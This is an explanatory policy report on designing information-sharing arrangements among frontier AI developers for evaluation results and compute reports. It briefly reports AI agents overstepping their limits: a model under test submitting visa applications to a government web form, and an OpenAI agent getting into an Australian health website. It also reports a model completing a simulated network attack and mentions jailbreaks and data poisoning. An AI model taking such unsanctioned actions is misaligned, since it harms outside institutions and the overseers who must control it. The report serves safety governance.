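# Designing arrangements for AI developers to share evaluation results and report compute

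## What is shared, with whom, and why it needs an arrangement

An AI information-sharing arrangement is a set of rules under which companies that build AI models share information about those models with one another, with an organisation that runs the exchange, or with a government. These are mainly frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models that are among the most capable available. They hold two kinds of information that others want. Evaluation results come from structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or will do when someone gets past its safeguards. Compute figures give the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

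Developers already publish some of this when they release a model, and some governments require more. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standing framework for the rest. It argued that people who have to deal with the risks would learn of them earlier, developers would adopt better safety practices, and policymakers could see what they are trying to regulate.

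### An evaluation result and a compute report

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network on which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

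That score should be reported with its test conditions. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI drew no conclusion about whether it could break into a well-defended system. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and AISI expected a larger budget to raise the score. The number of attempts matters too. If a model's true success rate is 30%, a tester who tries only three times will see no successes in about a third of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Scores also go out of date quickly. When AISI tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model, it finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

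A compute report is simpler. A developer states that a training run has begun or ended and gives its size in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform. European law already requires something similar. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing a compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP, a figure now under review. The law uses compute as a proxy for ability. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it presumes that a model above the threshold matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models. Compute is a rough guide to ability, but it is available before there is a finished model to test.

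Some proposals would extend the compute report well beyond a single training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all use of its chips, in chip-hours, and publish how the total divides between purposes such as research and serving customers. This would help outsiders judge whether a company had slowed its research, whereas a notice about one training run warns them that a particular model is coming.

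### Why outsiders have neither, and why publication falls short

To repeat the AISI test, an outsider needs the model, preferably before release, along with a suitable simulated network, a large budget for running the model and people who know how to attack a network. The developer controls access to the model. Even a government institute depends on permission from the developer and others. In October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the US administration had dropped its request that American developers withhold unreleased models from AISI, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The request had evidently put the institute's early access in doubt.

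Compute is also hard to see from outside because researchers can roughly count a company's chips but cannot see how it uses them. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025 (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). Epoch AI attributes this wide range to uncertainty over how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI work. Even a perfect count would not reveal the size of any one training run, since a company can use the same chips for a month to train one large model or to run a hundred small experiments.

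If developers published everything, they would release some evaluation results that are dangerous and other information that is commercially valuable. AISI could safely publish a success rate, but the prompts and tools that brought the ability out would be useful to an attacker as well as to a developer trying to close the same weakness. A competitor could use the start date and size of a training run to estimate roughly when to expect the next product and how strong it may be. For this reason, Kolt and colleagues would keep a model's architecture, training methods, data and compute out of any incident report that goes to other developers.

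Public disclosure can still cover some of what developers need to share. Several governments and AI companies signed a declaration in Paris in November 2026, and its commitments include disclosing frontier models' capabilities, limitations and risks, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that only non-sensitive evaluation results would go into the public directory, with no timetable and no sanctions. Developers would still need another way to share sensitive results, which are often the ones other developers most need.

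### Three developers and a host body

Suppose three rival developers, A, B and C, sell similar models to the same customers. They set up a host body, an organisation that receives, stores and passes on what participants report. Each developer evaluates its own models before release and sends the host body the results. Each also sends a compute report at the start and end of each large training run. The host body has a small staff and builds no models of its own. A written agreement specifies how much of A's report the staff may show to B and C.

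Now A finds that its unreleased model can complete a simulated network attack in some of its attempts. B is halfway through a larger training run. C is about to release a model that it tested for the same ability and cleared. But C used much less elicitation (the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts that bring out a model's full ability), so it may be wrong about its own model. B would learn what to look for from A's report, and C would have a reason to test again before release. Both would also learn that A has a stronger model on the way.

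The case is invented, but three real rivals have been moving towards something similar. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* expected the companies to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The parallel is loose because a body can set standards without handling its members' test results.

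### Who might receive a report

**A rival developer** can act on an evaluation result fastest, because it has its own models to test and safeguards to repair. It is also the recipient most likely to profit from anything else the report reveals. To address this, Kolt and colleagues would give participating developers information on risks, harms and safeguards, but give details of training, including compute, only to governments. B and C would then see A's evaluation result but not its compute report. Kolt and colleagues concede, however, that a technique for making a model behave as intended can be both a safety measure and a commercial asset, and they do not draw a precise line between the two. An evaluation result can also reveal something about compute, since rivals could take a sudden jump in A's score as a sign of a larger training run.

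The host body sees what all three developers send. It could notice that three models gained the same ability within a few months, which no single developer could know, and it could remove A's name before passing a report to B. But it would hold three companies' secrets in one place, and it would have only the powers granted by the agreement that A, B and C signed.

Of the possible recipients, only **a government** can change the law, bring in its own security specialists, or order a developer to act. Kolt and colleagues want any government recipient to be able to keep the information secure, understand it, and act on it impartially. They expect governments to need time to build that capacity, and suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each take the reports in their own field. A government's demand for reports can also change quickly. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, a US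 executive order required developers of the largest models to hand over safety test results. The Trump administration has since cancelled that requirement, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. An arrangement that relied on the US government as its only recipient would have failed at that point.

**The public** includes customers, journalists, academic researchers and attackers, and a developer cannot publish to only some of them. Kolt and colleagues therefore treat selected experts from universities and civil society as a separate group. These experts would receive roughly what participating developers receive, and would advise governments on what to ask for. A designer could give the experts a seat in the host body or attach them to a government agency.

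### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between sharing, reporting and incident response, though people often use "sharing" and "reporting" interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members, including the real counterparts of A, B and C, signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025.

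The Forum uses "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange in which participants both give and receive information, usually before anything has gone wrong. This exchange depends heavily on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government authority after a defined event, normally within a set period and under a legal duty. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. The affected developer's staff mostly lead this work, with outside help where needed.

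Events in October 2026 show how these activities can overlap. Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, 19 of them in August and one in May. The department had processed none of them, and Anthropic said that the activity had stopped. It published a report the next day. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relayed an Axios report that a White House task force now required AI companies to disclose and remedy such incidents, though the task force's statement specified no penalties. Stopping the model was response, and telling the department was the kind of notice the new rule requires. Continuing sharing would tell other developers how the model came to fill in the forms and which test would have caught it beforehand.

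Compute reports do not fit the Forum's scheme neatly. A notice to the European Commission is compulsory and goes one way, like an incident report, but it is triggered by training a large model rather than by something going wrong. It makes more sense to use mandatory reporting as the general category and treat incident reports as one case of it. The same compute figure would count as sharing if A sent it to the host body under a voluntary agreement.

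The Forum has an interest in where these lines fall, since its members are the companies that would bear any reporting duty. It wants reportable incidents defined narrowly, with the companies' input, and warns that developers will hold back if joining an exchange exposes them to reporting duties. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop two days after the brief, the Forum describes itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". A regulator might draw the lines elsewhere, but the distinction is still worth keeping because a form that suits a legal notice after an accident will probably not suit a test result that is only partly understood.

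### Four problems, and what a designer can know in advance

Any arrangement between A, B and C runs into four problems:

- **Incentives.** A bears most of the cost of a frank report, in reputation, legal exposure and hints to its rivals, while B and C get much of the benefit.
- **Verification.** B and C cannot rerun A's test on a model they do not have, or inspect A's chips, so they may be unable to tell a careless or false report from a sound one.
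- **Confidentiality.** The details that make a report useful can also help a thief or a competitor, and an exchange of plans or release dates between rivals can breach competition law.
- **Diverging interests.** A developer wants to discuss uncertain findings with its peers without penalty, while a regulator wants comparable reports on which it can act, if need be against the developer that sent them.

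Competition law affects what the host body may collect. *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law-firm analysis published by Mondaq, finds some reassurance in a 2014 US policy statement that properly exchanging technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. It adds that the statement does not necessarily settle whether developers may coordinate on models' capabilities or release timing, both of which A's report touches on.

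Kolt and colleagues list two further obstacles: developers may lack the staff to prepare good reports, and recipients may lack the staff to use them. Money would help with both, and neither is a conflict of interest.

A designer can work out some effects of an arrangement from its rules, without a trial. If the host body passes reports only to developers that contribute, C has a reason to contribute something, but the rule alone gives it no reason to contribute anything accurate. Other effects depend on how people behave once the arrangement exists. A's lawyers might take two days or two months to clear a report. B might recognise A as the source of an anonymous report from the kind of test it describes, a risk that Kolt and colleagues also raise. The reports that the host body sends to C might never lead anyone there to rerun a test.

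The Forum insists on getting the structure right from the start, before trust erodes and habits become difficult to change, yet it began with a limited trial among its own members. Both choices make sense if the designer considers how hard each mistake would be to undo. B cannot unlearn A's release date, so the rule on who sees release dates has to be right on the first day. The questions on the host body's form can be settled later, because the host body can add to them at any time.

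Many decisions fall somewhere between these. Kolt and colleagues, for instance, leave open whether a report should be due a fixed number of days before or after a model's release, or when the model reaches a certain level of ability or risk. A designer can reason that a deadline tied to release would miss a model that A uses only inside the company, but would learn only from the reports how often that happens and how long such a model stays in-house before anyone else hears of it.

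## Choosing the purpose, the members and the host body

A designer should begin by naming the decision that a report ought to change. Developer A, from the earlier example, has an unreleased model that sometimes completes a simulated network attack, and developer C is about to release a model that it tested less thoroughly. If the purpose is to make C test again before release, C needs to know within days what ability A found and roughly how A brought it out, but not A's release date or compute. If the purpose is to give a government time to warn hospitals and banks, the government needs the release date and probably the compute report, but not A's prompts.

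The designer can write beside each item on the reporting form who would act on it, what they would do and by when. An item that nobody would act on should come off the form, because collecting it only adds to what a thief could steal. Some items, such as the start date of a large training run, help a government plan but also help a rival. The designer can keep such items and have developers send them only to the government.

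The agreement should state its purpose narrowly, because the purpose limits what recipients may do with a report. If the stated purpose is only "AI safety", B's staff could argue that they may use A's results to guide B's next training run, because a better model might be safer. That argument would be much harder to make if the stated purpose were "testing and repairing one's own models against the reported ability".

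### Who should be a member

If the aim is retesting before release, every developer whose model might have the ability found in an evaluation should be told about the finding. That includes developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a warning arrives a week late, a developer that keeps its weights private can still withdraw its model or tighten its safeguards, but an open-weight developer cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

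But each new member is another place from which a report can leak. If every member independently had a 2% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with six members (1 − 0.98^6) and 33% with twenty. The 2% is invented, and real members would differ widely in their security. It would make sense to send full reports only to members that pass a security inspection, and to send the rest a short warning that names the ability and suggests a test.

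Setting the threshold for membership is harder. A compute threshold is easy to apply but misses a developer that reaches the same ability with less compute. A threshold based on test scores fits the purpose better, but someone has to choose the tests. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), Australia plans instead to cover every "frontier AI" company that wishes to operate in the country, but the government has yet to say which companies count.

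An arrangement that adopts an existing membership list will leave out an important developer, because no existing group includes all the likely candidates. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement had six signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has stayed outside the Forum. Its parent, SpaceX, has signed the White House's AI accord alongside Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, which does not list Microsoft or Amazon. The Canadian developer Cohere and France's Mistral joined the Paris declaration, BetaKit reports, while Google and Meta did not. Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in all three groups.

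### Four kinds of host

The smallest arrangement is an agreement between two developers. Anthropic and OpenAI tried something like it in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and both published what they found. Two companies can settle terms quickly, and each knows exactly whom it is trusting. But if every pair of developers needs its own agreement, the number of agreements grows quickly. Three developers need three agreements, six need 15 and ten need 45 (n(n − 1)/2 for n developers), whereas with a host body each developer signs only once.

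An industry club shares information among voluntary members. An industry standards body writes rules for its members and may also test models or certify testers. In a government-run scheme, a law or a public agency sets the terms. The table lists the usual tendencies of each, most of which are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Host | Speed | Trust | Coverage | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
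| Two-party agreement | Quick to sign; reports go direct | High, since each side can stop sharing | Two developers | None |
| Industry club | Long legal preparation, then fast | Fairly high while the club is small | Whoever the members admit | Low, if members pay and decide |
| Industry standards body | Slower, since members must agree on rules | Lower if the body can punish or publish | Wide only if law or customers demand membership | Depends on its board and funding |
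| Government-run scheme | Slow to legislate; can then set deadlines | Low for findings that are still uncertain | Everyone the law reaches | Independent of developers, exposed to politics |

An arrangement can be slow to set up but quick to pass on reports. The Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to establish information-sharing, and its members signed their agreement 20 months later. Now that they have settled the terms, a report could in principle reach every member on the same day. Australia announced its compulsory scheme in November 2026 with no draft law or start date, so its first report is presumably some way off. Once the scheme exists, though, the regulator could demand a report from a developer that would never have joined a voluntary group.

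A government can also take part without running the arrangement. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says it wants to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort and is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

For A, B and C, a club is probably the best place to start sharing evaluation results. They can act on the results at once, and they are more likely to show an uncertain finding to peers than to a body that might penalize them for it. Compute reports can have a different host, and should go to a government from the start, because they mostly help governments plan and rivals can misuse them.

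### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum already runs such a club. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing under the March 2025 agreement is voluntary, stays within the member firms and covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and the poisoning of training data.
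- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might report who is behind an attack or the route the attacker took.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

A's test result would count as a capability of concern, but its compute report would fit none of the categories. The agreement is therefore a precedent for only half of what A, B and C want to exchange.

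The announcement describes the sharing as narrow and aimed at risks to national security and public safety, but it does not list the permitted uses of shared information. The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether Google may use a result from OpenAI in training its next model. A, B and C should publish their agreement. It could allow a recipient to use a report to test its own models, repair its safeguards and defend its own systems, but not to plan a release or train a model to be better at the reported ability.

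In the year before the announcement, the Forum worked with the members' lawyers and technical experts to define what the firms could share and to put legal protections in place. It also tried out briefings on material that members had published. These covered OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models and several jailbreaks published by Anthropic, and the Forum made sure researchers at the other firms heard about them.

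In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported on the first year. According to the update, members had shared material ranging from security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols, and this had helped them make their models and systems safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test datasets on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. This is the Forum's own account, and while the Forum is well placed to know that sharing took place, the update does not show how much difference it made. It gives no count of reports, does not name the firms that sent them, and describes no case in which a report led a member to delay or change a release.

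The Forum's next step is a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. xAI would be an obvious candidate. The update does not specify whether these companies would have any say over the rules or only agree to follow them.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a second body with broader functions. The idea came from Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, who called for a US-led organization to assess the most advanced models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on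 the board, and start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

Hassabis wanted federal backing for this body. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Neither has happened. The federal plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). According to 李's summary of The Information's reporting, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn as *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed the federal plan, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

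The reported functions of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a provisional name, are:

- supporting outside testing of models before deployment;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- accrediting auditors.

This list includes neither an exchange of evaluation results nor compute reports. The Authority might write the form that A fills in, but A would still need somewhere to send it.

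When these reports appeared in late September 2026, the working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. A federal centre already does some of this testing, though 李 reports that some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up. The group also had not settled how the Authority and the centre would divide the work, or what the membership rules would be. Stan notes that nobody had set out any enforcement powers.

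As of December 2026, the Authority is best described as planned. OpenAI has confirmed the joint work, but the details still come from The Information's unnamed sources, and the launch window they gave has not closed. One news aggregator claimed that the body formally launched in October, but the Authority or one of its founders would need to confirm this before anyone relied on it.

Meta objects to the whole approach, although it signed the Forum's agreement. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports Meta's view that each company should take responsibility for its own products and that no private or public body should govern them all. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has also argued that developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This argument is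 weaker against sharing than against common standards, because C may have every reason to be careful and still not know about a test that only A has thought to run.

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, made a different complaint, accusing the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reports. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write them. 李 describes a similar worry that open-weight developers might face a new barrier to entry and struggle to take part in writing the standards. Many of them, along with Meta, would probably stay out of the first round of assessments. If their models later became capable enough, they could come under the standards and would then have to follow rules their competitors had written.

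Giving developers a say in the decisions would partly address the objections of Cohere, which has already agreed to common technical standards in the Paris declaration, but not those of Meta. A more open process is possible, though it usually takes longer. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), for example, invites industry, government, academia and civil society to write a framework for managing frontier AI risks by consensus.

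### The legal powers behind FINRA

The three companies are modelling the Authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. These firms fund FINRA, but its power over them comes from federal law. Almost every firm that buys and sells securities for the public must join, and a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do this business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, can overturn its penalties and can discipline FINRA itself.

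No law currently obliges AI developers to join a standards body, so a developer that disliked a finding could resign and go on selling its model. Supervision would also be difficult to arrange, because the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them (Fortune, 2026). The July plan would have put the AI body under the SEC, but that was part of the federal route, which stalled. Without that route, the founders would copy FINRA's funding but lack most of what makes its decisions binding.

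FINRA would be an imperfect model even with a law behind it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They warn that although FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry ones to guard against this problem, the public governors' own conflicts of interest can shift over time. They also point out that FINRA's inspections have never produced a national security secret. A body with early access to every developer's models would produce them regularly, so foreign spies would have good reason to target it.

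### Why nuclear operators inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies much more on peer pressure. US nuclear operators founded it in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team watches people at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and reports to the company's senior managers. INPO also grades the plants, and the chief executives learn at a private meeting how the plants compare.

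Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why competent, proud companies put up with this. They believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so well-run operators had a direct interest in how the badly run ones performed. Insurance added to that interest, because federal law requires every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. The operators' mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

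Peer pressure had limits even at INPO, which criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the board of the plant's owner, and the company's top executives left. Rees attributes INPO's success partly to the regulator's power.

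AI developers partly meet the condition of shared exposure. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, the government reviewed the incident. On the day it released the review's recommendations, it also announced compulsory rules for every frontier developer operating in the country, so one company's accident helped bring new duties on its rivals. But when one developer has an accident, its rivals may also win its customers. By contrast, most nuclear operators in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they could teach one another how to run a plant without losing business.

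The other conditions are mostly absent. Fladgate reports that Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, which would be the closest equivalent to INPO's inspections. The 2025 exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that such testing is feasible for models already on sale, but it was a single exercise and neither company inspected the other's working practices. Developers have no known common insurance pool that would make one developer pay for another's accident, and no US regulator licenses them to operate as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a plant.

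A designer could try to create some of these conditions. The host body could present its findings once a year at a private meeting with the chief executives of A, B and C. It could also ask insurers to offer better terms to members with good reports, although insurers would first need evidence that such members make fewer claims. A voluntary agreement cannot create the legal conditions.

### Votes, money, admission and expulsion

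The rules for running the host body can unintentionally favour the largest firms. Suppose two smaller developers, D and E, join A, B and C, and all five have votes in proportion to what they pay: 35 for A, 30 for B, 25 for C, 6 for D and 4 for E. A motion needs more than 50 votes. Any two of the large firms can pass it, since even B and C together have 55, but one large firm and both small ones have at most 45. So D and E can never change a result, even though they pay a tenth of the budget.

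One vote per member would help, but A, B and C would still have three votes out of five. FINRA deals with this partly by reserving board seats for small, medium-sized and large firms and by having public governors. The host body could do both. It would also need to decide who nominates the independent members, because outsiders chosen by A, B and C may not be very independent of them.

**Funding** gives the large firms another kind of influence. If A provides 35% of the budget and can stop paying at a month's notice, the staff will hesitate to tell B and C that A's report was careless. Payments fixed several years ahead would reduce that pressure. The size of the budget depends on the body's purpose. An exchange with a small staff could run on modest fees that even E can afford. A body that tests models itself needs expensive computing and scarce experts, and Hassabis expected most of the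 money for that to come from industry. This is a good reason to keep an exchange separate from a testing body, at least at first. Nguyen and colleagues suggest another division, in which industry money pays for shared testing equipment but not for writing the definition of "safe".

**Admission** rules can protect incumbents even when they look technical. If A, B and C choose the benchmark that defines a frontier model, they can set it just above D's score and write the other rules without D. If they set it too low, E could face testing costs that are a burden to E but negligible for A. The criteria should be public, and someone other than the existing members should apply them. Developers close to the threshold should be able to comment on rules that may soon cover them. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission has already suggested that the large developers' request for an exemption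 from competition law may be "moat digging", so restricting admission would also carry legal risk.

**Expulsion** is a weak threat in a voluntary exchange. C would lose access to A's and B's reports but could keep selling its model, and the others would no longer see what C was building. Members could also abuse the power by expelling a rival shortly before a big release. A sensible rule would require written reasons, a large majority and an appeal to someone outside the membership. It would suspend C's access to detailed reports before expelling it, and C would still owe the others confidentiality after it left. The host body should keep sending C short warnings about dangerous abilities after expulsion, because a developer that breaks the reporting rules may well be the one whose models most need another test.

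## Giving developers a reason to report truthfully

An agreement can require a developer to send reports, but the developer still decides how hard its staff look for dangerous abilities and how frankly they describe what they find. It will report fully only if doing so leaves it better off than keeping quiet, at least over several years.

Developer A can gain from reporting truthfully in three ways. It receives B's and C's findings, so it may repair a weakness before an attacker uses it. It lowers the chance of an accident at B or C that would bring new rules or public anger on the whole industry. It may also earn credibility, so that customers and officials believe its other claims. But credibility helps A only while somebody is checking. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models this with media that pay to investigate AI products and users who rely on what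 they find. In this model, once safe products spread, users stop checking and adopt everything, and unsafe developers return to exploit them. If real customers behave like this, a reputation for candour will be worth least after a long period without incidents.

Despite these gains, A could lose its lead, damage its reputation or face legal trouble by reporting. A developer that reports a problem can look more dangerous than one that kept silent about the same problem, and someone harmed by the model could use the report as evidence in court.

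Developers have some incentives to exaggerate. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that they benefit from alarming capability results, because a model that could help attack a network also sounds like a powerful product. Findings about how often a model misbehaves get less attention. A developer might therefore report an impressive attack promptly and in detail, but say little about how often its safeguards failed.

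### Free riding and withheld research

Free riding means taking the benefit of a shared effort without contributing to it. If A spends months finding a reliable test for a dangerous ability, B and C can use the test with a small part of the effort. Each developer would like the others to do this work. A free rider can hold back its findings, or it can do little testing and share everything it finds, which is harder to spot.

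Developers also withhold safety research they have already done. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that former researchers thought the company had become wary of publishing papers that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look bad. Sandhaus and colleagues found in *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) that some self-driving car companies likewise treated the safety knowledge in their crash data as a competitive edge.

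Developers sometimes leave research unpublished because writing it up takes time or because the results would help attackers, not because they are free riding. Outsiders usually cannot tell which reason applies, so a developer that withholds results for commercial reasons can give a more respectable one.

### A repeated game between A and B

A simple game shows when A would share anyway. Suppose developers A and B each send the other one report per round. Each developer gains b from the report it receives and loses c by sending its own, where c covers staff time, lost lead and legal risk. Each values a gain in the next round at d times the same gain now, where d is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. A developer that catches the other withholding a report permanently stops exchanging reports with it.

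If both always share, each earns b − c per round, worth (b − c)/(1 − d) in total. If A withholds and B always notices, A gets b once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good for A when:

(b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b, which simplifies to d ≥ c/b.

With b = 10 and c = 4, A would share if it valued the next round at least 40% as much as this one.

In practice B will often fail to notice. Let p be the chance that B detects withholding in any one round. A then gets b now and, with probability 1 − p, faces the same choice next round. The total value of withholding, W, satisfies W = b + d(1 − p)W, so W = b/(1 − d(1 − p)). Sharing holds when:

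(b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b/(1 − d(1 − p)), or p ≥ c(1 − d)/(d(b − c)).

With b = 10, c = 4 and d = 0.9, the chance of detection, p, must be at least about 7.4% for A to do as well by sharing as by withholding. Sharing is worth 60 to A, while withholding is worth about 69 if p is 5% and about 53 if p is 10%.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured b or c for a real developer. How the answer changes with the inputs is more useful than its exact value. The table holds b at 10.

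| Situation | c | d | Lowest p at which A shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 4 | 0.9 | 7.4% |
| A race makes each report costlier | 7 | 0.9 | 26% |
| A closer race | 8 | 0.9 | 44% |
| The cost nearly equals the benefit | 9 | 0.9 | 100% |
| A has a 30% chance of leaving the market each round | 4 | 0.63 | 39% |
| A has a 50% chance of leaving each round | 4 | 0.45 | 81% |

The chance that A will leave lowers d because A discounts reports it may not be there to receive. If A knows that this is its last round, it loses nothing by being excluded afterwards and will withhold however good the detection is. If both developers know when the arrangement will end, neither has a reason to share in the final round. Neither then has anything to lose by withholding in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never share at all. Leaving the agreement open-ended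 would therefore be sensible.

Even in calm times, a developer may have reason to withhold a single damaging report. Suppose A normally loses 4 by reporting, but this quarter it has found something that it would lose 20 by disclosing, perhaps because disclosure would delay a release. Withholding the report risks future sharing worth 54 (0.9 × 60), so A will disclose only if p, the chance that B finds out, is at least 20/54, or 37%. If A would lose more than 54 by disclosing, it will withhold the report even if B is certain to find out. Developers could therefore share routine reports regularly and still withhold the most important one.

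Experiments on AI races give some reason to expect the cost of reporting to rise as competition tightens. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of private risk, and found that falling behind led to unsafe choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the payoffs of a similar two-company race. An unsafe choice earns 2.4 in a round instead of 1.0 if the rival plays safe, and 2.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival does not, but the risk accumulates and matters later. Withholding a report has the same timing, since A saves c today and risks its membership later. But these games are about safe development, not disclosure, and a developer's lawyers and board may behave differently from a person playing a game.

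A developer that falls behind also has more to learn from the leader, so its b may rise along with its c. The leader has less to learn from the others. If its b is only 5 and its c is still 4, p must be at least 44% for it to share. The developer with the most advanced model may therefore be the hardest member to keep honest, even though the others need its findings most.

In the game, a report is also either sent or withheld. A real developer can send a thin report that mentions an ability but leaves out the elicitation that produced it. A thin report burdens the developer less than a full one and is harder to detect than a withheld one. The value of p depends on the detection methods, which have to work on thin reports too.

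### Two models of sharing security information

Economists studied a similar problem when the US government began encouraging companies to share information with one another about attacks on their computers. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms, each protecting one set of information. A firm's chance of a breach falls with its own security spending and with the portion of the other firm's spending that benefits it through sharing. The model assumes that a breach at one firm does not affect the other's profits and that sharing costs nothing.

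Even under these friendly assumptions, the firms do not share unless someone makes them. In the simplest version of the model, suppose each firm would spend 10 on security if it were alone, and half of what a sharing firm spends also protects its partner. If both share, each can spend about 6.7 and be as safe as before. But if A takes B's information and shares nothing, A spends only 5, while B spends 10. If A does share, B cuts its own spending, so A has less to learn from B. Gordon and colleagues show that if each firm chooses how much to share, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither firm wants to change alone) is no sharing.

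If an outside body can enforce sharing without cost, both firms are better off, though not always more secure. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still gains because it saves more than it expects to lose. This trade would be worse in the case of AI developers, since much of the harm from an accident could fall on people outside the industry. C should therefore have to keep doing a minimum amount of its own testing while it receives A's results.

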